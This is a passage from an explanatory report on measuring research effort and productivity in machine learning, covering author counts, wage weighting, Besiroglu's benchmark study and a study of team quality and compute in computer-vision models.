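Patents offer some evidence from outside academic culture. Bloom and colleagues cite 2009 work by Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors were getting older when they first patented and that research teams were growing. Patent law restricts whom an applicant can name as an inventor, so academic customs are a poor explanation for these trends. This makes the burden of knowledge more plausible as a general explanation for growing teams, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in AI teams it explains.

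Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, studied 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 across 23 fields. The number of authors per paper rose in many fields. Over the whole period it averaged 3.5 in computer science, 5.7 in medicine and 1.5 in philosophy. They also gave each of a paper's n authors a credit of 1/n and added up each person's credits for each year. The average total per author fell. They suggest that large collaborations take more effort, that researchers are adding "gift" authors who contributed little, or both.

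A 1998 study by Flanagin and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that gift authorship was already widespread in medical journals. The gift may go to a senior colleague, or to a junior one who needs publications. Its effect on the counts depends on who receives it. If two pairs of researchers each write a paper and all four put their names on both, team size doubles from 2 to 4 and papers per author double from 1 to 2. But the number of unique authors stays at four, and each author's fractional credit stays at one half.

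Swapping names among people who publish anyway therefore inflates team size without changing the number of unique authors. It also can't explain the fall in average fractional credit. Credits add up to the number of papers, so the average is papers divided by unique authors, and it falls only if the number of unique authors grows faster than the number of papers. That could happen because projects need more people, because gift authorships go to people who would otherwise have published nothing that year, or because the database splits more authors into duplicate records than it used to. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues can't distinguish these causes.

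The number of unique authors therefore measures research effort better than authorships or team size. Adding people who are not otherwise active authors can still inflate it. If a head of department who published nothing else that year joins the second paper in the example, the count rises from 5 to 6 without any extra research.

Author counts can also appear to fall at the end of a series because the last year is incomplete. In Li and colleagues' conference data, which stop in the middle of 2024, the number of AI authors starts to climb in 2015 and peaks in 2023. They attribute the peak to the spread of AI into many areas, but 2023 is also the last complete year, so the peak may only reflect where the data end.

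### Two ways of using wages

Counting unique authors gives a first-year student the same weight as a leading scientist. Analysts use wages to weight researchers differently. They can divide a field's total research spending by a wage or, if they know only who the authors are, weight each author by typical pay for the job. Both methods give an effective number of researchers, meaning research effort adjusted for pay.

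The author method and the spending method agree if all the money goes on salaries. With a reference wage of $100,000, the five people in the example cost $1.09 million a year, and dividing by $100,000 gives 10.9 again. If the group also spends $500,000 on computers, the spending method gives 15.9 and the author method still gives 10.9. The difference matters in AI because computing is expensive and forecasters often want to separate its effect from that of people.

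Bloom and colleagues use the spending method for most of their cases. They divide spending by a wage, which they measure as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They do this because pay rises as the economy grows, so the same hundred researchers cost more each year. With raw spending, effort would appear to grow and productivity to fall even if those researchers found as many ideas as before. Their spending total includes equipment and materials.

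Both methods assume that pay tracks research ability. Bloom and colleagues rely on this when they say that their measure gives less weight to less talented recruits. Weighting authors by pay relies on it too, and in the example an engineer counts as much as 7.5 students.

That ratio is hard to defend as a measure of research ability. A doctoral student accepts a low stipend partly in exchange for training, and many students do most of the work on their papers. A company may pay an engineer for skill at building products, or to keep a competitor from hiring them. The total also depends heavily on the weight. If each engineer counted as two reference workers instead of three, it would fall from 10.9 to 7.9.

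Changes in pay can also look like changes in effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field already receives a lot of money, doubling its spending may not double the real research input, because part of the money pushes up prices. If companies bid against one another and the engineers' pay doubles to six times the reference wage, the effective number rises from 10.9 to 19.9 with the same five people at work. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed at one year's pay, but would then miss any real change in who takes these jobs.

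### The marginal researcher

The main objection to the spending method is about which wage to use. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that dividing spending by an average wage removes the adjustment for talent that Bloom and colleagues wanted.

Suppose a field has five equally able researchers who earn $100,000 each, then hires five more who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $500,000 to $750,000. Dividing the new total by the original $100,000 wage gives 7.5 effective researchers, which is right because the newcomers add as much ability as two and a half of the first group. Dividing it by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 10, which is just the number of people.

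Dividing spending by the average wage always gives the number of researchers. Let w be the pay for one unit of ability, Z the total ability in the field and L the number of researchers. Spending is w × Z and the average wage is w × Z/L, so their ratio is L. Dividing spending by w would give Z, but nobody can work out w from average pay without knowing how able the average researcher is.

Bloom and colleagues divide by the average income of college graduates, not of researchers, so the objection applies only as far as the two move together. They concede a related flaw. As more people go to college, the average graduate may be less able, and the wage series may then understate how much pay has risen for a graduate of constant ability, which would exaggerate the growth of research effort. They got similar results when they used output per person instead of the wage. In an appendix to a newer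 version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare their own head count of American researchers with the effective number from Bloom's team. The two have grown by similar factors since 1960, as Ekerdt and Wu's argument implies.

To estimate how far researchers' average ability has fallen, Ekerdt and Wu built a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to do research based on what they would earn. Their key evidence is that researchers who leave research earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the colleagues they leave behind. If the people who switch are close to the borderline between research and other work, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one, and expanding the field lowers its average ability.

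The number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The model implies that their average ability fell by 49%, mostly because college education expanded. The latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which uses data up to 2021, again reports that average ability fell by half. It concludes that research productivity, adjusted for ability, has declined half as much as earlier work found.

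The correction can move r across the threshold that forecasters care about. With a plain head count, Ekerdt and Wu get a difficulty parameter of 1.8 for the American economy when λ is 1, which makes r about 0.56. Allowing for falling ability raises the growth rate that their model predicts in the long run by a factor of 1.85. That rate is proportional to r, so r rises to about 1.03. (The figure of 0.27 from Erdil and colleagues rests on other data for effort and a different period.)

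Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu's appendix reports that American scientists and engineers in a survey cohort first interviewed in 1997 scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a 1979 cohort, with no such shift among other workers. Inventors who started patenting more recently also receive fewer citations for their early patents. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent result may partly reflect experience, because having more to learn could make people of the same ability less productive early in their careers.

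These estimates all concern American research as a whole, and the effect in machine learning could be larger or smaller. Machine learning has expanded much faster than other research, which should lower average ability by drawing in more marginal researchers. But high pay and excitement about AI may have attracted very able people from physics, mathematics and other fields. In the invented field from the first section, the number of authors grew from 100 to 1,000 in ten years and r was 1.3. If average ability halved over the decade, effort grew only fivefold and r is 1.9. If it instead rose by half, effort grew fifteenfold and r is 1.1.

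## Besiroglu's 2020 study of vision, language and graph learning

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, is the most direct test of whether author counts correlate with benchmark gains. It measures research productivity in machine learning the way Bloom and colleagues measured it in chips, crops and medicine.

The thesis covers computer vision, natural language processing (programs that translate text or answer questions about it) and machine learning on graphs. According to a summary by Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, the number of vision researchers grew about tenfold, yet the state of the art advanced no faster. He reports the same pattern for language and graphs.

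### The benchmarks and the author counts

A graph here is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the members of a social network. Pixels lie in a regular grid and words come in order, but the number of links may vary widely from one point in a graph to another. Most graph models handle this by combining information from all the points linked to each point. They then predict a missing link or a property of a single point or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

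| Field | Well-known benchmark | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | COCO | Finds and labels the objects in a photograph | Average precision |
| Language | SQuAD | Answers questions about a Wikipedia passage | Share of answers that match a human's |
| Graph learning | Cora | Assigns each paper in a citation network to a topic | Accuracy |

Besiroglu collected 93 benchmarks, 56 of them in vision. Their scores can't be added up because they are in different units. A point of average precision, for example, isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy. Yearly rates of change are easier to compare.

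Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors who published on each field's topics in Web of Science and arXiv. Including arXiv adds people who only publish preprints, but it also means the count can grow just because posting preprints becomes more common.

Clancy describes the measure as a plain head count and mentions no weighting by wage, which could change the result substantially. Suppose a student has a weight of 0.4 and a company engineer a weight of 3, as in the previous section's example, and engineers rise from 10% to 30% of a field's authors while students make up the rest. The average author's weight then rises from 0.66 to 1.18, so a tenfold rise in authors becomes an 18-fold rise in effective researchers. Measured productivity would fall by more than it does with a plain head count.

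The inflation described earlier does not affect the study's data, which end by 2020, before language models made it easy to write extra papers. Data collected today would not have this advantage.

### How fast productivity fell

The thesis puts the decline in research productivity at between 4% and 26%. These must be yearly rates, because a field that has ten times the researchers and makes progress at the same pace has lost 90% of its productivity, far more than 26%. Productivity falls by 90% in less than eight years at 26% a year, and in 56 years at 4%.

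The estimates range from research productivity halving every 17 years to halving every 2.3 years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it halves every 13 years for the American economy as a whole. For chips, they estimate a decline of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. The decline in machine learning is therefore somewhere between slightly slower than in the whole economy and much faster than in chips, one of the worst cases in their study.

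The range does not rank the problems by difficulty, because the decline in productivity also depends on how fast a field adds researchers. When progress is steady, productivity is inversely proportional to the number of researchers. A field that hires 5% more people every year loses about 5% of its productivity a year, and one that hires 30% more loses about 23%, however hard the work is. Young fields that grow from a small base will therefore tend to show the steepest declines. In contrast, Clancy notes that research effort and yield growth for cotton and wheat both stayed roughly constant for long periods, so productivity did not fall.

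### Standing on toes and standing on shoulders

Output per researcher can fall because too many people are working at once or because the remaining problems are harder. The idea production function separates these two causes.

The first effect is known as standing on toes, or stepping on toes. Suppose that several teams are looking for the same improvement to an image classifier and that each has a 1% chance of finding it in a given year. With 10 teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%, and with 20 it is 18.2%, so doubling the teams nearly doubles the chance. With 100 teams the chance is 63%, and doubling them raises it only to 87%. In the equation, λ has dropped from 0.93 to 0.45. Measuring progress by the state of the art makes this worse, since only the best score counts and a team that arrives second with the same idea does not raise it.

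The second effect, standing on shoulders, works over time. Earlier results can make later ones easier to reach, as when a team starts from a published model instead of building its own. To see this in the equation, multiply both sides by A, which gives the absolute size of each year's step:

yearly increase in A = θ · A^(1−β) · I^λ

If β is below 1, the same number of researchers makes larger steps as the technology improves, which economists describe as standing on the shoulders of their predecessors. If β is above 1, the steps shrink because earlier researchers have used up the easy ideas. Bloom's team found a β of 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of density makes the next year's step 1.7 times as large. For the American economy they found 3.4, so a doubling of productivity cuts the step to about a fifth.

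At a β of 0.2, past work helps researchers a lot, but not enough to keep growth constant. Their productivity, as Bloom's team defines it, still declines.

Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews, by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, that pool published estimates of these effects. The reviews find only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, but fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input. If machine learning is similar, crowding would explain a good part of the decline that Besiroglu measured. For example, if λ is 1/2, ten times as many authors supply only about 3.2 times the useful effort, the square root of ten. If the pace of progress stays level while the number of authors grows tenfold, the problems have become about 3.2 times harder, and crowding accounts for the remaining factor of 3.2.

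The two explanations call for different forecasts. With λ at 1/2 and difficulty held fixed, 100 people working for ten years achieve about three times as much as 1,000 people working for one year, although both groups put in 1,000 years of work. A forecast based only on total author-years would be the same for both groups, which is correct if λ is 1.

### Estimating the two effects

Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum, which an analyst can fit by ordinary regression:

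log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

λ is then the effect of more authors at a given level of the technology, and β is the effect of a higher level at a given number of authors. This runs into trouble with benchmark data at once, because in many years nobody sets a new record. Growth is zero in those years and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Dropping the empty years would leave only the good ones.

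A related problem is that a raw ratio of gains to authors drops to zero in a year without a record and jumps when one is set, although the researchers may have been equally productive throughout. The productivity curve that Clancy reproduces from the thesis comes from a statistical model that smooths out these jumps, but the curve's shape therefore depends partly on the model.

Besiroglu later worked on these difficulties with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, and they evaluated four approaches in a survey. Dividing one growth rate by another gives rough estimates. Regression on logarithms is good when there is enough data. The other two treat progress as partly random, with an upward drift, small fluctuations and occasional leaps. One fits that model to the data alone and does best when data are abundant. The other also uses prior assumptions about the parameters, which helps when data are scarce.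 Most benchmark histories are short, so the last approach is the natural choice, but its estimates depend heavily on those assumptions.

The thesis also contains less independent evidence than its 93 benchmarks suggest. Besiroglu counted authors by field, so all 56 vision benchmarks share one series of author counts. Adding benchmarks measures progress in vision more accurately, but it doesn't show how progress would have differed if the number of vision researchers had changed differently. The study therefore has only three histories, one per field, for estimating how author numbers affect progress, and the number of authors rose in all three.

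### The ceiling at 100%

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as a benchmark nears that limit, and this alone may explain part of any fall in productivity. The invented field from the first section, where the number of authors rises tenfold and log-odds gains stay steady, shows how large this effect can be. The table measures the field's history in five ways, with gains given as rates at the start and end of the decade.

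| Measure of progress | Yearly gain at the start | Yearly gain after ten years | Gain per author over the decade | Yearly change in gain per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, P/(1−P) | 0.30 | 6.0 | doubles | +7% |
| Proportional cut in errors | 15% | 29% | falls 5-fold | −15% |
| Log-odds | 0.30 | 0.30 | falls 10-fold | −21% |
| Percentage points | 7.5 | 1.4 | falls 55-fold | −33% |
| Proportional rise in accuracy | 15% | 1.4% | falls about 100-fold | −37% |

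An analyst who used the proportional rise in accuracy would report a hundredfold fall. Log-odds have no upper limit, so using them instead removes the ceiling and reduces the fall to tenfold, or 21% a year. The ceiling is therefore responsible for a factor of ten in this field. Differences as small as these in how scores are converted into progress could account for most of the spread in the thesis's range.

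The odds row is awkward because by that measure each author became more productive. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which steadily growing effort should eventually produce steadily growing technology. In the invented field the odds grow by the same proportion every year, so letting A stand for the odds satisfies this rule. The proportional growth of the odds is the log-odds gain, and productivity falls tenfold in that row. But the rule assumes that proportional growth is the right thing to expect, which people still dispute.

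### The objection that progress is linear

American corn is a real example of the point about the cooks, whose fixed yearly addition is a shrinking percentage. Clancy describes it in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (2023), an essay for the OECD. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields grew from about 100 bushels to 150, so the same yearly gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Bloom's team would count that as a fall in productivity, while their critics think the researchers are as good at their jobs as ever.

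Clancy replies that growth theory already allows for this. The standard models assume that a fixed amount of real resources produces a fixed number of new ideas, much as in the objection. In these models, resources include everything that supports research, such as computers and laboratories, and these improve as the economy grows.

The essay gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists each time, but equipment spending per scientist rises from $20,000 to $80,000. Better-equipped scientists should take larger steps. Under what Clancy calls seemingly reasonable assumptions, the steps grow just enough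 for a constant number of researchers to keep the percentage growth rate constant. The data from Bloom's team don't fit that prediction, so the team concludes that ideas are getting harder to find.

This reply is at least as strong for machine learning, where the main equipment is computers, which have become cheaper for decades. But it depends on a chain of modelling assumptions. A simpler answer for the fields Besiroglu studied is that the objection explains why growth slows when the number of researchers stays the same, whereas in vision that number rose tenfold.

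If Clancy's cooks each add one recipe a year and their number grows smoothly from one to ten over a decade, a stock of ten recipes reaches about 49, and its annual growth rate rises from 10% to 20%. If each researcher likewise adds a fixed amount of technology, a tenfold increase in researchers should have accelerated growth, unless the stock of technology had also grown tenfold.

On a benchmark, the base that researchers improve on may have grown. In the hypothetical field, the odds of a right answer rise twentyfold, so steady gains in odds would look like slowing progress in log-odds. Whether vision researchers became less productive or had a larger base to improve on depends on which scale one thinks is natural, and the data can't decide that.

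The two sides dispute whether to call the result a decline, but the choice makes little difference for prediction. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the equation describes researchers who each add a fixed amount to the technology, so an analyst who believes in linear progress can use it and get the same forecasts. Clancy is also careful with the word "decline", pointing out that nobody has measured ideas directly and that a decline could come from institutions, such as the habit of judging scientists by citations, as easily as from nature.

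### Whether the authors were working on the benchmarks

A more damaging possibility is that most of the new authors were not working on the benchmarks. A field-wide count includes many people who never worked on a given benchmark, and if their share has grown, the count overstates the fall in productivity on that benchmark.

Clancy finds the same complaint about crops and chips too weak to reverse the conclusion. Research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, depending on the measure. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of that research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. Clancy doubts the share fell that much.

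The required fall of 90% is less far-fetched for vision, because new tasks and datasets have multiplied and authors have spread out over them. If a field has ten times the authors and five times as many benchmarks in active use, each benchmark has only twice as many authors as before. Research productivity on each benchmark has then halved, which over ten years is a decline of 7% a year instead of 21%.

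Dividing by benchmark overcorrects, however, because researchers reuse methods across benchmarks. An image classifier developed for one dataset often becomes the starting point for models on many others, so people who never work on a benchmark may still help to raise its score. Erdil and colleagues list such help from neighbouring fields among the inputs that analysts can miss. The true number of authors per benchmark is probably between two and ten times the original figure, with a field-wide count giving the upper end.

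Some of the reported gains may also not be real. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 surveys covering vision, language, graph processing and other fields, and found that reported advances often disappear when examined more closely or apply less widely than researchers had hoped. If the share of illusory gains stayed constant, the rate at which productivity declined is unaffected. If that share rose as competition grew, true productivity fell faster than the thesis reports.

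### What a forecaster could have used

At the start of Besiroglu's series, a forecaster who expected gains to rise in proportion to the number of authors would have predicted that progress in vision would become ten times faster. In the invented field, that would mean going from 50% to 95% in one year instead of the ten it actually took. A forecaster who ignored author counts and extended the existing trend would have been much more accurate.

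This counts against models like Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which Erdil and colleagues describe as the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. In that case, ten times the researchers bring ten times the growth rate indefinitely. No benchmark history in the thesis supports that for vision. But as in the invented field, the result fits a λ of zero as well as a larger one.

A modest acceleration could also have escaped notice on a single benchmark. If a benchmark sees five new records in ten years and the pace doubles halfway through, the expected numbers are 1.7 records in the first half and 3.3 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Across 56 such benchmarks, the expected numbers are 93 and 187, a difference nobody would miss. The actual evidence is stronger than one benchmark would provide but weaker than 56 independent ones would, because a single new method can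 set records on a dozen benchmarks in the same month. The evidence against a tenfold acceleration is therefore solid, but the evidence against any acceleration is much weaker.

The survey that Besiroglu wrote with Erdil and Ho reaches a similar view of effort measures in general. They report that no measure of research input often improves the fit over a model that leaves effort out, and they consider it futile in many cases to let the data choose the right measure.

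### What has happened to the benchmarks since

Soon after the thesis, the AI Index report for 2021, which Ott and colleagues cite, noted that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening and that language models were outpacing the tests for question answering and language understanding. Both developments reduce recorded gains, although a field that outpaces its tests may be advancing quickly.

Anyone who extended Besiroglu's series past 2020 would therefore run into the saturation problem described earlier. Switching to harder tests avoids the ceiling but breaks the series, since a low score on a new benchmark does not continue the old curve. Critics have also long complained that researchers tune their models to popular tests. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, sets out this criticism alongside a defence of why benchmarks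 have worked. If the critics are right, the last gains on an old benchmark overstate progress while the ceiling understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Later work has mostly stopped using scores to measure progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the methods survey's results for several kinds of software, where progress means needing less computing for the same performance. This measure has no ceiling at 100%, but the data are scarce because papers seldom record running times as carefully as scores.

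Counts from paper databases are still in use. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates returns to research for vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For language, it starts with the number of published natural language processing papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, on the grounds that a paper count gives more weight to people who produce more. The estimates of r, the returns to research, fall on both sides of 1, and the article calls its measures of research input and output very imperfect.

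## Team quality and computing power in 136 computer-vision models

Besiroglu's thesis covered only three histories, and the number of authors rose in all of them. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu and colleagues instead compared individual papers from the same year. They asked whether papers by stronger teams, or papers that used more computing power, made larger improvements on earlier models.

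Their main interest was economic growth. An economy can add computers faster than scientists, so they wanted to know how much research with deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, depends on equipment. To isolate the effect of the computers, they also had to measure team quality, which is useful to forecasters.

### Scoring a paper by its gain

The 136 models date from 2012 to 2021. Ninety-six classify images on ImageNet, and 40 find objects in photographs on MS COCO. Besiroglu and colleagues started from 46 publications in an earlier dataset and added papers from arXiv and Papers with Code, taking the best model from each paper. They give the size of the full dataset as 151 models in one place and 148 in another, but the regressions use 136.

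Machine-learning papers usually report their own result next to a baseline, the score of an older model that the new one is meant to beat. The study measures each paper's log-odds gain over the median score of the baselines in use at the time. A model that scores 78% against a median baseline of 75% has a gain of 0.17. Using the median makes it harder for a team to look good by picking a weak baseline. A paper can beat its baseline without setting a record, so the study measures what single papers add, whereas the thesis followed the state of the art.

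Few papers state how much computing they used, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it in two ways and averaged the results where they could. One method counts the operations needed to run the model on a single example, then multiplies by the number of examples processed and by three, because training also involves a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. The other multiplies the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips commonly used for training) by their running time and actual speed. For example, five GPUs that each run for two days at 30% of a peak speed of 10 trillion operations a second perform about 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Compute varied by a factor of about 10,000 among the ImageNet models and about 100 among the COCO models.

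### Reducing a team to one number

The usual measures of a researcher's standing work badly for teams in a young field. The h-index, for example, is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Citations take years to accumulate, so even a gifted doctoral student scores close to zero.

Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to find a better measure. For up to 20 authors per paper, the input includes each author's h-index, publications and citations over several years, and the rank of their institution. It also includes the institutions' grants, the number of authors from universities, governments and companies, and the team size.

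The network's layers narrow to a single unit, which reduces everything the network has learned about the authors to one number. To predict how many citations the paper will receive and how highly ranked its journal or conference will be, the network can then only multiply that number by a constant and add another, with an allowance for the publication date. A number that predicts both well has to summarise much of what can be learned from the authors' records. Besiroglu and colleagues call it human capital and use it as their measure of team quality.

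They then tested it on 4,081 papers that were not used to train the network. The number accounted for more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, roughly four to five times as much as the h-index, publication counts or earlier citations did. That comparison favours the network because it has far more data to draw on than any single indicator, but its squared prediction errors were still at least 40% smaller than those of a linear method with the same inputs. It also worked on 1,230 test papers by people with no more than two earlier publications each, where most of the usual indicators had little or no predictive power. The result for venues is less certain because only 1,312 of the test papers had a known venue rank.

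The computer-vision papers were not in the training data, so a paper's own later citations could not raise its team's score. Good benchmark results attract citations, and a score that already reflected those citations would seem to predict the results.

The score measures ability only in part, because team size is one of its inputs. Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as total research input adjusted for quality, so a large team of ordinary researchers could score as well as a small team of excellent ones.

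### What a stronger team and more compute go with

The regression has the same form as the idea production function, with one observation per paper:

log(gain) = year effect + a · log(team quality) + b · log(compute) + controls

Here a and b are the elasticities of the gain with respect to team quality and compute. The year effect is a separate constant for each year, so the elasticities come from comparing papers published in the same year. The controls are whether a model used extra training data and whether it re-implemented earlier work. A second version adds a time trend. The table gives the elasticities with their standard errors in brackets.

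| Models | Team quality | Compute | Team quality, with trend | Compute, with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (96) | 0.246 (0.086) | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.350 (0.085) | 0.140 (0.029) |
| COCO (40) | 0.352 (0.165) | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.319 (0.158) | 0.253 (0.090) |
| Both (136) | 0.278 (0.088) | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.298 (0.076) | 0.176 (0.017) |

When both tasks are pooled and no trend is included, doubling team quality is associated with a gain about 21% larger, and doubling compute with one about 11% larger. The range within two standard errors is 7% to 37% for team quality and 7% to 14% for compute. For COCO alone, the range for team quality is from almost zero to 60%. These figures come from the revised version of January 2023. *Research Policy* published the study in 2024, according to Research Professional News (2024), and the published estimates may differ.

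Teams do not necessarily explain more of the differences between models, despite their larger elasticity, because compute varied so much. On ImageNet, a 10,000-fold difference in compute is associated with a gain 2.8 times as large. For team quality to account for the same difference, the strongest team's score would have to be about 64 times the weakest's. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that, in their plots, performance is much more weakly associated with team quality than with compute.

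Team quality and computing power also don't account for most of the variation in individual papers' gains. The reported fit of the pooled model implies that about a third of the papers gained either more than 1.7 times or less than 60% of what the equation predicts from their team and compute. The 21% effect is an average over many papers and is small next to that scatter, so a forecaster who used it to predict one paper's result would often be badly wrong.

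Pooling the tasks is also debatable. Besiroglu and colleagues report that a statistical test favoured a single model, but their log-likelihoods, which are higher when a model fits better, suggest otherwise. The log-likelihood is −95.6 for the pooled model with a trend and −83.0 for the two separate models combined. Separate models always fit at least as well because they have more parameters, but this gap looks large for the number of extra parameters. The rows for ImageNet and COCO therefore deserve as much attention as the pooled row.

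### A score without a unit

Unlike compute, which can be counted in arithmetic operations, team quality has no natural unit. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the size of the score hard to interpret. It also means that the standard errors understate the uncertainty in the elasticity for teams.

The problem is the network's last step, which multiplies the score by one constant and adds another. If an analyst adds 1 to every team's score, a change in the second constant can cancel it, and every prediction about citations and venues stays the same. But two teams that scored 1 and 2 now score 2 and 3. A 21% difference in gain that went with a doubling of quality now goes with a 50% rise in quality, so the elasticity between the two teams becomes 0.48 instead of 0.28. The citation data give no reason to prefer either version.

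The study is therefore stronger evidence that better-scoring teams make larger gains than it is for any particular estimate of the effect's size. A forecaster can't use 0.278 as λ in an equation based on head counts, because doubling the number of authors is not the same as doubling this score. The estimate does fall within the range from older research, mostly on patents and national economies, which put the elasticity for researchers between 0.10 and 0.85. Besiroglu and colleagues list those earlier estimates in an appendix.

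### Dropping papers and changing the window

To check whether a few unusual papers drove the results, Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the COCO model on all 9,880 samples that leave out three papers. For ImageNet and the pooled data, they drew a million random samples that leave out five. Most of the estimates stayed close to the originals, which suggests that leaving out a typical set of papers changes little. But the random samples cover 1.6% of the possible choices for ImageNet and 0.3% for the pooled data, so they could easily have missed the five papers whose removal would change the estimates most.

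Besiroglu and colleagues also varied the window within which papers count as contemporaries. With a short window, the papers in each group were written with nearly the same state of knowledge, but there are few of them. With windows of 6, 12 and 18 months, the pooled elasticity for team quality was 0.294, 0.245 and 0.218, while the elasticity for compute stayed between 0.132 and 0.150. The 12-month estimates should match the main estimates of 0.278 and 0.145 because both describe the same model, but they differ, and the researchers don't explain why. The difference is well within the margin of error, and using the 12-month estimate would lower the effect of doubling team quality from 21% to about 19%.

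Compute is statistically significant at the usual threshold in nearly all of these runs. Team quality is not in several, including ImageNet with 18-month windows and a trend, where its elasticity falls to 0.184 with a standard error of 0.121. These results lend some support to the doubt that team quality matters at all, though its estimated effect is positive in every run.

The equation assumes that a lab can make up for a weaker team with more compute, though each further drop in team quality takes more compute to offset. At the pooled elasticities, a team of half the quality needs nearly four times the compute to achieve the same gain. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption with a more flexible equation and found the data consistent with the assumption. However, vision research in the 2010s is an easy test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models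 whether compute can replace researchers at AI companies, which is a separate question.

### Stronger teams and bigger fields

The year effects make the comparison between papers fair, but they remove the information needed to forecast the whole field. Suppose one team has a quality score of 1 in 2014 and another has a score of 2, and by 2020 every team is ten times as strong. The table shows two ways the gains could have changed.

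| | Weaker team's score | Its gain | Stronger team's score | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.121 |
| 2020, if stronger teams do not speed up the field | 10 | 0.100 | 20 | 0.121 |
| 2020, if they do | 10 | 0.190 | 20 | 0.230 |

Within each year the stronger team gains 21% more, so the regression gives an elasticity of 0.278 in both cases. The year effects absorb any difference between 2014 and 2020. The extra effort did not speed up the field's progress in the first case, but nearly doubled its pace in the second.

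The thesis found that the number of vision researchers grew about tenfold with no acceleration in the state of the art. If the elasticity between teams applied to the whole field, and ten times the authors meant ten times the team quality, gains should have become 1.9 times as large. The lack of acceleration is compatible with that elasticity if problems also became about 1.9 times harder. It is equally compatible if a team's advantage comes from being better than its rivals, because improving every team at once would then not increase gains.

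The study can't settle this because the year effects also absorb difficulty. All papers from one year face the same level of technology, so comparing them can't show how progress slows as that level rises. Without a difficulty parameter, r can't be estimated. For their projections of American growth, Besiroglu and colleagues chose a value equivalent to a difficulty parameter of 0.5, based on their survey of older work, where estimates range from below zero to nearly 1.

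The comparison between teams could overstate or understate how much strong teams help the field as a whole. When a company hires a leading researcher away from a university, its score rises and the university's falls, so part of its larger gain is taken from another team. But strong teams also help their competitors. The Residual Network, an image-recognition design published in 2016, became a common starting point for other people's models. Because those models all benefit from it, comparing them doesn't measure its inventors' contribution. If such spillovers are large, adding strong teams could help a field by more than 0.278 suggests.

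### The papers that are missing

The dataset includes only models whose papers gave enough detail to estimate their compute. Each model also had to beat its baseline, because the regression uses the logarithm of the gain, which is undefined for gains of zero or less.

Leaving out failures probably makes strong teams look less valuable than they are. Suppose a weak team's projects gain 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 with equal chance, a strong team's gain 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 with equal chance, and only projects that gain at least 0.10 are published. The strong team's average gain is 50% larger across all projects but only 20% larger among published ones, because the weak team's 0.05 projects go unpublished.

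The requirement to report compute could have the opposite effect on the compute elasticity. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that papers with large training runs report more detail, and that teams with expensive hardware take more care to use it well. Their sample would then contain too many efficient users of compute, which would exaggerate the benefits of compute. They expect this bias to be small, partly because leading conferences ask authors about their hardware. However, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that papers still report computing resources insufficiently despite such requirements.

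The same work suggests that peer reviewers don't filter strongly by resources. Among papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2024, accepted papers used more GPUs and had more authors on average than rejected ones, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. This evidence comes from later years and from research on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It also leaves out unsubmitted projects.

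The choice of tasks also matters, because ImageNet and COCO offer plenty of labelled images. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that compute may bring smaller returns where data are scarce, as with protein structures, which are expensive to determine in the laboratory. They expect researchers to gather or simulate more data wherever a problem is important enough. That may be true in the long run, but it gives a forecaster little help with a field in its first few years.

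### Skill, fame and hidden compute

A network trained to predict citations will learn whatever attracts them, including fame. Readers may cite a well-known professor's paper more often than an equally good paper by an unknown researcher. Besiroglu and colleagues concede that nobody knows how closely citations and journal rank track scientific merit.

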